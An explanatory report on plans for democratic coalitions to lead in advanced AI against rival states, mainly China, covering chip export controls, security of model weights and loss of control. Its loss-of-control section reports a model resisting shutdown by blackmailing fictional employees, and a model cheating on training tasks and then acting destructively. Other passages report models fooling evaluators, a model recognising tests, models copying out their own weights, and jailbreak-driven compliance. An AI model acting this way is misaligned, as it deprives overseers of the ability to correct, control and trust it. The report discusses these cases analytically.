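# Allied-Coalition Plans for Advanced AI That Treat Rival States as the Main Threat

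## What the alliance plans propose and which dangers they address

Allied-coalition plans for advanced AI are proposals for a group of democracies, led by the United States, to develop the most capable AI systems before rival states can, and to stay ahead afterwards. A rival state is a government that the planners regard as a military and political adversary, nearly always China. Company heads, researchers and former officials have written such plans since 2024. Some plans would mainly withhold chips from the rival, while others would have allied governments build the strongest systems together. The version in which the coalition also offers outsiders benefits for joining is called the entente strategy.

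The plans all start from the claim that advanced AI will decide who holds military and economic power. A state with far better AI could design better weapons, break into its enemies' computers and automate much of its economy. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in AI much smarter than people to be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991, when the ground war took 100 hours. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues for hurry in *The Adolescence of Technology* because each generation of AI can help to build the next, so whoever leads may pull further ahead and become hard to catch. Both conclude that democracies must develop such AI first, and that they should neither sell nor leak the means to a state that might overtake them.

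The weakest part of this argument is probably its assumption that AI will deliver its advantages quickly. In *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era*, a paper from the research institute RAND, Mazarr and Agachi (2025) agree that AI will sort states into stronger and weaker ones, but warn that this may take longer than some enthusiasts claim. The gains they have in mind come from applying AI to thousands of separate tasks in business, government and the armed forces. If they are right, a lead of a few months is worth much less, because a rival has time to catch up before the lead produces an advantage.

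### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people do, but writers set different thresholds for it, even within one organisation. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* requires performance equal to that of the most capable humans. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), also requires the AI to do the work more cheaply than the relevant humans. Amodei writes instead of "powerful AI", a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. The definition matters because MacAskill's draft treaty has a deadline that runs from the arrival of AGI, and he would let an expert committee decide, if necessary, when AI has reached that threshold.

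*Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Which models qualify changes over time, so the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines "frontier" by capability, not by a fixed threshold of size or computing power.

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model and, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary*, define how it behaves. Training a frontier model takes enormous sums of money and many chips, but the finished weights are a file, and anyone who copies it has the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called *open-weight*.

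*Export controls* are legal limits on selling or giving foreigners access to chips, chip-making machines or models. *Nonproliferation*, a term from nuclear policy, means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Writers on AI use it in two different ways. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small pariah states, and think every nation has an interest in this, which would include China. Aschenbrenner wants a democratic coalition to win the race and then enforce nonproliferation on the rest of the world.

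*Alignment research*, finally, is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend.

### A rival's lead, misuse and loss of control

Hendrycks and colleagues sort the threats to national security into rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI systems. The list fits the alliance plans well if "rogue actors" is widened to include anyone who does harm with AI.

The coalition's *lead* is the number of months a rival would need to reach the coalition's present AI capability. The planners fear that the rival will take the lead instead. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI might make the ocean "transparent" and reveal the hidden submarines that nuclear deterrence partly depends on. A state with that ability could threaten a nuclear power with much less fear of retaliation. In this forecast, the danger comes from a government using an AI that does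 exactly what the government wants.

*Misuse* is harm that people or states do using an AI system, and it has already happened. Amodei reports large-scale cyberattacks led by AI, including state-sponsored espionage. He worries more about biological attacks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, but a contagious agent was beyond its members' abilities. Few people have both the skill and the desire to release a plague, but an AI system that could guide an ordinary person through the work would make the skill unnecessary.

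*Loss of control* occurs when AI systems act against their operators' intentions and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The closest Amodei's essay comes to an example is a laboratory experiment. When researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were going to shut it down, it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the switch. Models from the other major developers often did the same. This falls short of loss of control because people were watching. Critics also object that such experiments entrap the model. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognise only afterwards. He cites a case from Anthropic's real training environments, in which a model cheated on its tasks against instructions and then behaved destructively in other ways, as if it had concluded that it was a bad person.

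The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two ways a developer could end up with such a model. First, the goal that developers set in training may be a poor stand-in for the one they had in mind. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers correct more often. Second, a model may draw the wrong lesson from its training data. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

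None of the main planners denies that this kind of failure could have more serious consequences, but they differ in how much weight they give it compared with other dangers. Aschenbrenner calls the control of AI much smarter than people an unsolved but solvable technical problem and says failure could easily be catastrophic, but he also thinks the free world's survival is at stake in the race with China. Amodei rejects the view that AI systems will inevitably, or even probably, turn against people, but considers it a real risk. He fears states using AI to seize power more than small groups using it to destroy. The Chinese Communist Party comes first on his list of those who might seize power, which also includes democratic governments and AI companies. MacAskill is also concerned about countries within the coalition, and wants no single country, including the United States, to end up in control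 of superintelligence.

The World Internet Conference report, whose writing group is mostly based in Beijing, ranks the dangers differently. It puts misuse and crime, false information and failures in critical systems first because these have already done harm. It classes loss of control as a catastrophic risk and says that the conditions that could trigger such risks are still poorly understood. Its five areas of risk do not include a rival's military lead, because the report does not cover military AI.

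### Why a measure against one danger can fail against another

Aschenbrenner, Hendrycks and colleagues, and MacAskill all want model weights secured against theft. With vetted staff, guarded buildings and encryption, a coalition might prevent a foreign intelligence service from stealing a frontier model. These measures don't address the danger of a model misbehaving while its owner uses it, because the owner has chosen to run it and give it work inside those protections.

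MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought distinguishes between "secure" and "safe" models. A model is "secure" if nobody can steal it, even with a state-level cyberattack, and nobody can realistically alter it into an unsafe one. It is "safe" if developers have tested it extensively to minimise the risk of loss of control, and if it cannot help rogue actors carry out catastrophic plans. A developer could fully protect a model against theft without knowing whether it is safe.

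Protecting model weights from rival states can also reduce the risk of losing control of AI. Aschenbrenner argues that a state that stole the weights might proceed with less caution than the original owner, so guarding them also lowers the chance that somebody else loses control. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system with access to cloud computing has opportunities to copy its own weights out, which a barrier against outgoing copies should make harder.

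But a misaligned model can do damage without leaving its owner's servers, since the owner may have connected it to an energy grid or set it to work on the next model. According to the same report, the risk of losing control depends partly on how important the systems the model interacts with are, what it can reach, and what it has permission to do. Keeping these within bounds takes time and money, and the report warns that competitive pressure may lead companies and governments to skimp on it. A coalition that wants to stay ahead by having AI do AI research faces that pressure.

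Export controls also address only some of the dangers. They can slow a rival's training runs, but they do not restrict the models that the coalition's own companies train, and a terrorist who rents a model over the internet needs no chips. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps against that terrorist but not against a rival government, which can train its own model without the refusals.

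Alignment research can reduce one danger while making another worse. If it succeeded completely and AI systems did exactly what their operators told them, loss of control would no longer be a danger, but operators could misuse the systems more easily. Amodei points out that today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and people sometimes refuse. Aschenbrenner describes a ruler whose robotic army and police obey perfectly, and who therefore no longer has to fear coups or popular rebellions.

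This doesn't make the measures useless, but it does mean that a government cannot combine them into a single quantity called "AI security" and ask for more of it. *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* (Predd, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also describes a dependence in the other direction, in which people will keep meaningful agency alongside AI only if relations among competing powers stay stable enough for anyone to build the arrangements this requires.

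### The techno-democracy proposals of 2020 and 2021

The idea of a technology alliance of democracies predates these plans. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine argued for one in *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (Foreign Affairs, 2020). China, they wrote, had passed the United States in 5G networks, digital payments, face and voice recognition and commercial drones, and had done more to form an overall strategy even for AI and semiconductors, where America was still ahead. The same month, the Center for a New American Security, the think tank Fontaine led, published a blueprint, *Common Code* (2020). It proposes a group of ten countries, plus the European Union without a vote, that would decide by consensus and have no formal treaty. The group's work would be mostly economic: a consortium for chip factories, which cost $10 billion to $20 billion each, common export controls on chip-making machines,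 investment in digital infrastructure, technical standards, and norms for surveillance technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* raises two objections to such groups: their agenda may be too broad to deliver on anything, and they leave out countries such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the digital competition with China takes place.

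The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan American body, took up the idea in its 2021 final report. The report's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter* warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era". Its chapter on allies, *A Favorable International Technology Order*, proposed an Emerging Technology Coalition with seven areas of work, including standards, joint research, data-sharing, export controls and talent. ThePrint reported that the commission also recommended formal AI defence and intelligence agreements with Australia, India, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Vietnam. The commissioners feared lost markets, Chinese-built infrastructure and the spread of digital repression. The seven areas include neither superintelligence nor AI that escapes its operators' control. Even so, some of the same countries and people reappear in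 later plans. Eight of the ten countries in the CNAS blueprint are among the nine founding members in MacAskill's draft, and Eric Schmidt, who chaired the commission, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*.

### Three designs, and what it means to be responsible for a risk

The plans written since 2024 follow three designs. Amodei favours a supply-chain coalition, in which democracies keep chips and chip-making machines from the rival while private companies go on building the models. Aschenbrenner predicts a US government project with allies, in which the leading American companies merge into a national-security effort and a coalition of democracies forms around it. MacAskill sets out a treaty for a jointly owned project, in which allied states invest in one organisation that develops AGI and vote on its decisions according to their shares.

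Whichever design a coalition picks, somebody has to be responsible for each danger. *Institutional ownership* of a risk means that a named body has the mandate, means and authority to deal with it, and answers for the result. The World Internet Conference writers say responsibility should follow who actually controls the models and their permissions, who has the information, and who can respond. The NSCAI commissioners found such ownership missing in 2021, when the US State Department had no clear lead for emerging technology and allies regularly said they did not know which senior official to contact.

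Countries seem to find it easier to establish mandates than to secure the means to carry them out. World Internet Conference writers assessed 24 countries using information up to August 2026. Most were relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

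Defence ministries and intelligence services would probably take responsibility for the risk of a rival's lead, since they have watched foreign weapons programmes for generations. Much of the responsibility for misuse falls to police forces and export-control offices. Responsibility for loss of control is harder to assign, because the problem starts within the coalition, in a company or project that it badly wants to succeed. A body responsible for this risk would need to see test results before a model went into use and have the power to order the model shut down. It would also need staff who could tell whether a model behaves well only when observed, because Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise that it was being tested in some of its pre-release tests.

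## A coalition of democracies that controls the chip supply

The supply-chain coalition requires less of governments than the other designs, since private companies keep building the models and no state gives up authority over its own affairs. Amodei described the idea in two paragraphs of *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), a long essay about the good that AI might do, and called it his "current guess" at the best approach. He took the name "entente strategy" from the title of a forthcoming RAND paper. But not all RAND researchers favour racing ahead. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, call an all-out race to AGI a serious risk to American security. By June 2026 Amodei had expanded the idea into a programme of six tasks for what he now called a "global coalition".

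### From military power to chips

The argument starts with how much work a state could give to powerful AI. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), imagines a country with 100 million AI "geniuses". It could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacturing, weapons research and intelligence, and still have more than half left. A state without such AI, or even one three years behind, might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

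In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei considers two reasons why the weaker state might be safe anyway. First, it might have nuclear weapons, but he worries that powerful AI could get around them, for example by manipulating the people who operate them or attacking the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never reach a point where a nuclear response made sense. Second, the weaker state might defend itself with its own drones and cyberdefences. Amodei thinks these would only work with AI about as good as the attacker's, which the weaker state lacks.

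He sees no reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself. In 2024 he wrote that, if anything, AI helps autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. So democracies have to get ahead deliberately, which requires something they have and the rival cannot easily get.

A coalition of democracies could control the supply of chips, unlike most ingredients of AI, because so few companies can make them and nearly all of those companies are in the United States or allied countries. China has excellent researchers, plenty of data and cheap energy. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) concluded from Chinese models in late 2024 that competence was widespread and that available computing power might be what mattered. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest single bottleneck to powerful AI, and thinks that withholding them from China may be the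 most important thing democracies can do.

### How control of the chip supply works

Companies in several countries contribute to making an advanced AI chip. Companies such as Nvidia and AMD design it in the United States, and a factory, usually in Taiwan, prints the design onto silicon. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) reports that TSMC in Taiwan makes 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and that its only major competitors are Samsung in South Korea and Intel in the United States. To print the finest patterns, these factories need machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, which only the Dutch company ASML can make. Japan, South Korea, Germany and Britain hold key patents or supply other inputs, such as silicon wafers. According to O'Keefe, the United States and its democratic allies account for more than 90 per cent of the supply chain's total value.

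A stage of chip production that one or two companies dominate is a *choke point*, and whoever governs those companies can shut a buyer out. No country governs all of them, which is the practical reason for a coalition. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion, the writer Sebastian Mallaby called complete independence in AI a "crazy objective", since even the United States relies on Dutch machines and East Asian factories. If Washington barred Nvidia from selling to China while the Netherlands kept selling ASML's best machines, China could build its own chip factories. China could also buy chips instead of making them if both governments blocked only the machines.

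The controls therefore have to cover chips, the machines that make them and the upkeep of machines already sold. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a paper on American and Chinese AI published in May, China cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines but still has access to older deep ultraviolet ones, and to technicians and spare parts for them. Anthropic wants allied governments to cut off this access as well. China also cannot yet mass-produce high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that keeps AI chips supplied with data. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans, under which Huawei would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

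With a gap that size, one might expect Chinese models to be years behind. In May 2026, however, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months" and admitted that the estimate was uncertain. It has three explanations for why the lead is so small:

- Smugglers bring banned chips into China. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.
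- Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. US export law covered the sale of chips but not their use from a distance, and a bill to change this passed the House of Representatives by 369 votes to 22 in January 2026 but had not passed the Senate by May.
- Chinese labs train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called *distillation*. They open thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect the answers.

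Anthropic wants the US government to close all three routes. It recommends tighter controls and larger enforcement budgets to stop smuggling and the use of foreign data centres. It suggests countering distillation with a law making clear that collecting answers in this way is illegal, and by having American labs share more information with each other and the government. Having fewer chips could also make distillation harder, because a lab needs a minimum amount of computing power to do it well.

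If the leaks are what keeps China close, closing them should widen the lead, which Anthropic thinks could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028. But the same facts could also mean that Chinese researchers are good at making do with less computing power. Anthropic replies that discovering efficient methods also takes computing power, because a lab has to run many experiments to find one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't settle how much of China's progress comes from the leaks and how much from its own research. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the restrictions, because it competes with the labs it wants to restrict.

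Even a 24-month lead is shorter than the three years in Amodei's comparison with swordsmen. The comparison would apply only if AI progress sped up enough for two years to matter as much as three do in his example. He expects progress to speed up, because AI is already helping to build its successors.

Denying chips to autocracies also has a time limit. Amodei doubts that the coalition can hold them back for more than a few years, because they will eventually build their own. He still opposes selling them chips, arguing that China is determined to have its own chip industry whatever the United States sells it, so sales would only help it in the meantime. The plan therefore depends on powerful AI arriving before Chinese chip-making catches up. If powerful AI takes fifteen years instead, the coalition will have lost its main source of leverage before it arrives.

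Export controls also cost allies money. In *The Transatlantic Artificial Intelligence Calculus*, a RAND study, Giambertoni (2026) considers the limits on ASML's sales to China necessary. But those sales help fund ASML's research, which benefits American AI hardware, so a coalition that restricts them tightly could slow its own progress.

The United States has already tried to write such a coalition into law. In its final days, the Biden administration published the "AI diffusion rule", which covered exports of the most powerful chips and the storage of advanced model weights worldwide. The rule sorted countries into three groups (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). A small set of close allies faced almost no restrictions, countries under an arms embargo faced the tightest, and most of the world was in between. The Trump administration moved to repeal the rule before it was due to take effect in May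 2025. Countries in the middle group had reason to conclude that their access to chips depended on who was president, which makes it harder to persuade them to choose a side for decades.

### Military strength and an offer to outsiders

In the 2024 version, the coalition's stick is the "robust military superiority" that democracies would gain by applying their better AI to defence. Its carrot is a share in the benefits of powerful AI, which it would offer to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 initiative, in which the United States offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology if they gave up military uses. Zelikow and colleagues write that the initiative had notable successes and notable failures.

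As more countries accept the bargain, the remaining adversaries become isolated. Amodei hopes they will eventually accept it too, and stop competing with the democracies in order to share the benefits and avoid fighting a stronger enemy. At best, this could lead to an "eternal 1991", in which the democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Cold War ended.

Anthropic describes in its May 2026 paper how such a lead could sustain itself. Countries would want to work with whoever had the best AI, so the coalition would grow, expanding both the market for American models and the group of states that sets the rules. In the paper's other scenario, where China stays only a few months behind, Huawei and Alibaba build data centres across poorer countries and run cheap, second-rate models in them. The two companies can spare older chips for export because labs in China use American ones, which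 they have bought under licence, smuggled or rented. So the export controls would also make the coalition's offer more attractive, because China would have less to offer.

The coalition also has to decide what to hand over. O'Keefe points out that a country could accept chips or model weights, leave the agreement and keep them. Access to models that run elsewhere, help with adapting them to local needs, or cash would be safer gifts. Amodei similarly worries that governments in countries with weak legal protections could seize very large data centres and use the AI inside for their own ends. But an offer may not look very generous to recipients if the coalition can switch off everything in it. O'Keefe notes that some people in poorer countries already feel that nuclear benefit-sharing fell short of its promises.

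The most doubtful step is probably the last one. China's leaders would have to watch their rivals gain overwhelming military superiority and then accept the deal, when they could instead spend more, steal more or threaten war before the gap became too wide. The physicist Max Tegmark rejects the strategy as fundamentally flawed and against America's security interests. Amodei himself wrote that it would be "very difficult" and would take extraordinarily wise decisions about how to balance incentives and pressure.

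### Six tasks for the coalition

The strategy in the two 2024 paragraphs does not address loss of control. That concern becomes part of the strategy in January 2026, when Amodei admits that taking time to build AI carefully is in "genuine tension" with staying ahead of autocracies. He proposes denying autocracies chips for a few years, which would give democracies a buffer they could use to develop AI more carefully, though they might not use it that way. In its May paper, Anthropic adds that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without proper safety measures and make governments reluctant to regulate.

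Anthropic's evidence that Chinese labs are careless mostly concerns misuse. As of 2025, only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In an American government test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. But a developer may be unable to correct or stop a model even if the model refuses such requests.

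In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives the coalition six tasks:

- Members share chips and chip-making machines freely with each other and work together to deny them to adversaries. He calls two bills then before the US Congress, MATCH and OVERWATCH, a good first step and wants allies to consider similar laws.
- They coordinate their policies on biological, cyber and autonomy risks, the last being his term for AI systems acting on their own. Companies would then face compatible standards, and regulators could learn from each other. Police and intelligence services would cooperate against misuse, for example by terrorists who want to build biological weapons.
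- They spread the benefits of AI, including to developing countries. If members aligned their rules for approving medicines, for instance, drugs developed with AI could reach patients sooner.
- They defend each other, and make sure that together they produce enough cyberdefences, drones and secure computing power for classified work.
- They reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home. For the United States, Amodei suggests a ban on using fully autonomous weapons domestically, and an end to the government's bulk purchases of citizens' data from private companies.
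- They help each other through economic crises, because mass unemployment in one country could spread to the next.

Only the fifth task reads like a condition of membership. Amodei writes that members "should have to" reject repression and "must" have safeguards. He says only that the safety policies will work better, and burden companies less, if countries coordinate them. He expects less democratic countries to meet "the coalition's standards" before they join, but he doesn't say whether those standards would include safety tests. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes the plan mainly as an alliance of like-minded democracies walling themselves off from autocracies.

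Work on loss of control would happen within each country. Amodei bases his plan for this on the Federal Aviation Administration, which decides whether aircraft are safe enough to fly in the United States. Outside experts would test every model above a certain size in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other risks grow faster. If a model posed an unacceptable risk in one of these areas, the government could block or reverse its release.

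Anthropic (2026) released a more detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, alongside the essay. Anthropic wrote it mainly for the US federal government and encourages other countries to adapt it. The Decoder reports that it covers developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days.

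For biological and cyber risks, Anthropic also recommends ways for society to limit the harm if something goes wrong, such as stockpiling protective equipment and making the internet's software more secure. It suggests much less for loss of control. On its web page *Policy on the AI Exponential* (not Amodei's essay of the same title), the company calls this part of its agenda "less developed" and says it needs much more work across the field. The Decoder found only a general direction there, which is being able to detect and shut down AI systems that have gone wrong.

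The coalition would also currently have little American law to coordinate. *Toward a Federal Framework*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS that covers events through June 2026, finds that the most ambitious state bills on frontier AI failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. A federal framework was still only a stated goal, so Japanese or Dutch regulators would have had no American federal tests to align their own with.

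Amodei does not think his proposals will be enough forever. The most powerful systems may, "perhaps relatively soon", resemble weaponisable nuclear material more than they resemble aircraft, and threaten humanity and not just public safety. Governments might then need more aggressive measures, which he doesn't describe because he thinks rules written too early tend to miss the real dangers. This is reasonable for domestic law. But states control nuclear material partly through international inspectors, and the six tasks include no inspectors and no procedure for members to decide when stronger measures are needed. If such systems do arrive soon, the coalition would have to set up both during the emergency.

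### A coalition that assesses threats

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* gives loss of control a more prominent place. Its authors are the historian and former diplomat Philip Zelikow, Carnegie's president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Eric Schmidt, and RAND's president Jason Matheny. Cuéllar and Matheny later commented on drafts of Amodei's June 2026 essay. The four want the US government to be formally responsible for evaluating both what the worst people and governments could do with the most advanced AI and the threat of losing control of a highly capable, misaligned model. They take no position on how soon AGI will arrive or how dangerous it will be, and argue that governments need to be able to find out for themselves.

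Zelikow and colleagues propose two circles of countries. The inner one would start with what were then called the British and American AI safety institutes. These had already tested models from three leading companies before release. Other allies would join one by one, and Zelikow and colleagues warn against automatically including all of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The work would be secret and sometimes dangerous. Evaluators would have to train models specifically to be capable of terrible harm in order to learn what an enemy might build, which the paper describes as a "morally challenging necessity". Zelikow and colleagues expect private companies to do most of this work under contract, because governments cannot match their money and staff.

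The outer circle would be a group of states that supply computing power, drawing on the choke points in the supply chain. Surprisingly for a plan about hostile powers, China would be welcome to join if it set up its own safety institute. The paper notes that allies who work together on nuclear defence also belong to the much wider Nuclear Suppliers Group. China's inclusion seems hard to reconcile with export controls that aim to keep chips from it, and the paper does not explain how the two would fit together.

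Zelikow and colleagues leave regulation to each country rather than to the evaluators, partly because companies would have to trust the evaluators with their secrets. An evaluator who found signs that a model might escape control could tell the national authorities, who would decide what to do. The evaluators would have a clear mandate to look for such signs and, if governments paid for the work, the means to do it. National governments would keep the authority to stop a model, though some of them might be counting on that model to stay ahead.

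### Safety as a condition of membership

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who previously worked at OpenAI, published *Chips for Peace* in July 2024, three months before Amodei's first essay on the subject. Both plans start from allied control of chips, borrow from Atoms for Peace, and promise benefits to countries that join. But members of O'Keefe's coalition would make three commitments, the first of which is to regulate frontier AI at home. Any frontier system developed or used on their territory would have to meet common standards for preventing global catastrophes, including loss of control. Members would also commit to sharing the benefits and to keeping outsiders from developing or acquiring high-risk models.

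An international organisation would publish the standards, and each state would write them into its own law. The organisation's inspectors would check whether states complied, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does with nuclear safeguards. Members would also review each other, and powerful members would use their intelligence services to check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would end its access to advanced chips and AI software. The agreement would not cover models that lack dangerous capabilities.

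Making safety a condition of entry changes the purpose of the export controls. In Amodei's plan the controls keep adversaries behind, while in O'Keefe's they stop countries outside the agreement from using laxer rules to attract companies or building dangerous systems that members have agreed not to build. A friendly democracy that refused to regulate its AI companies could keep its access to chips under Amodei's plan but lose it under O'Keefe's.

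The rule would also apply to the United States, where most of the leading developers are. Its allies have some leverage in principle, since American companies depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and Taiwanese factories. O'Keefe wants procedures that restrain the more powerful members from acting alone. But the threat of expulsion would probably work much better on a small member than on the United States, which designs the chips and protects several other members militarily. O'Keefe acknowledges that governments may be lenient with their national champions, and that it may be harder to get a state to regulate its own military AI projects than its private companies.

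To join Amodei's coalition, China would have to give up AI-powered repression, which comes close to asking the Communist Party to govern differently. O'Keefe leaves open whether membership should be limited to democracies. If non-democracies were allowed, China could join by regulating its frontier developers and accepting inspections, without changing its political system. He thinks admitting China may become necessary, because the agreement would be seriously weaker if China built its own chip industry and stayed outside.

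O'Keefe's plan would be slower to start, because governments already coordinate export controls, whereas common safety standards would require them to agree on what makes a model safe. O'Keefe concedes that nobody yet knows how to solve all the technical and practical problems. Current training methods depend on people being able to judge whether an AI's behaviour is good, which gets harder as the behaviour becomes more complicated. He also doesn't know whether inspectors could verify compliance at an acceptable cost. Zelikow and colleagues considered his idea worth pursuing but took no position on it, because governments had not yet worked out how to deal with their own AI companies.

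O'Keefe suggests that the agreement could at first look much like COCOM, the committee through which Western states coordinated export controls during the Cold War. If so, it might be hard to distinguish from Amodei's coalition at that stage. The founding terms would probably still have to include the safety condition, because a government that already receives chips without regulating its developers has little reason to vote for a rule under which it could lose them.

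## A US government project with allies inside it

A supply-chain coalition leaves private companies to build superintelligence, and Leopold Aschenbrenner doubts that the US government will let them finish. According to Fortune (2025), Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, was little known outside AI safety circles until he self-published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* online in June 2024. He has since started a hedge fund of the same name. In *The Project*, the essay's fourth chapter, he compares letting a start-up build superintelligence to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb, and he expects the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

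### Why a company could not keep the weights

Aschenbrenner supports export controls but trusts them less than Amodei does. In *Situational Awareness* he argues that electricity, more than chips, will limit the largest data centres, and that in ten years China added roughly as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He concludes that China could outbuild America and steal whatever else it needed.

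A thief could steal a finished model's weights from an AI lab, or the methods for training the next model. In 2024, Aschenbrenner thought the methods were the more urgent worry. He expected them to become worth at least as much as a tenfold increase in computing power, and someone could explain the essentials in an hour's call. Thousands of people in the labs knew the most important secrets, and the labs had hardly checked their backgrounds. The weights would matter more once a model could do AI research by itself, because a state that copied such a model could immediately use it to develop a successor, however far behind that state had been.

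Aschenbrenner thought Google DeepMind might have the best security of any lab, yet it placed itself at level 0 on its own scale. Level 4, the top of the scale, would give a company some chance against the most capable states. He doesn't expect competition to improve security, because a lab that accepts a 10 per cent slowdown to become more secure falls behind the others, even though the country would be better off if every lab did the same.

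Aschenbrenner also thinks the companies would fail if they tried to protect their model weights. He cites an unnamed security expert's estimate that China could probably steal the weights despite an all-out private effort, if it made the theft its first priority. The expert thought only something close to a government project would bring the probability down to single digits. A government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and call on the National Security Agency, which knows how states break into computers. Aschenbrenner wants data centres to have no outside connection and the physical security of a military base, and researchers to work in rooms that keep out eavesdroppers.

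One anonymous estimate is weak evidence for such an important claim, although AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) also argues that keeping weights from foreign adversaries would take unprecedented security. The government's own security record is mixed, and Aschenbrenner's list of successful break-ins includes the theft of 22 million of its security-clearance files. Putting the government in charge also wouldn't replace the hardware. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a later study of how such a project might work, warns that components from existing supply chains could carry Chinese "trojan horses" into its data centres, and that moving production to America would take years.

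Aschenbrenner writes that security alone is enough to make a government project necessary, but his evidence supports only a government role in securing labs. The government could guard a private lab, vet its staff and test its defences while the company's managers kept deciding what to train and when. He needs a separate argument about power to justify moving those decisions to the government.

### Who should command superintelligence

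Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to be, at least at first, the most powerful weapon there is. Democracies have decided that elected governments should control the military, so he argues that the head of a company should not command superintelligence any more than the nuclear arsenal. He thinks such a person might even be able to overthrow the US government without the help of employees, because AI would have replaced most of them by then.

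The companies' internal safeguards don't reassure him. He writes that the labs' special governance structures collapsed the first time they came under strain, apparently referring to November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and had to take him back within days. Constitutions, courts and generals who refuse illegal orders have lasted much longer. The US military could already seize power, and it is restrained by these institutions rather than by private companies with their own nuclear weapons.

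This argument works better as a case against company heads than as a case for the government. Generals can refuse an order, but the robotic forces that Aschenbrenner fears in a dictator's hands would not, and the Project would give a president the means to build them. Courts and elections would then have to restrain a government that no longer needed soldiers to agree to its orders.

He suggests some safeguards. Congress, and even the vice president, did not know about the Manhattan Project, so he wants the Senate to confirm The Project's key officials. He expects Congress to be involved anyway, because The Project would cost trillions of dollars, and he hopes that allies will provide further checks. But he also writes that scarcely anyone has worked out what a sane chain of command would look like. This is a large gap, because a sane chain of command is one of his main reasons for wanting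 the government in charge.

Adam Thierer rejects government control altogether in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He writes that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management or public ownership in the name of safety, security or jobs. That history is a reason to be suspicious of such calls, but it can't show that the case for controlling AI is wrong. Few earlier technologies had a serious chance of letting their owners overpower the state.

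### Too fast for regulation

Aschenbrenner would accept ordinary regulation if AI developed slowly. But he expects an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems take over AI research and perhaps a hundred million of them make ten years of progress in one. If regulators spent a few years on evaluations and standards, they would finish long after the systems were out of date. He thinks managing this will be "more like fighting a war", with life-and-death decisions every week and no clear data.

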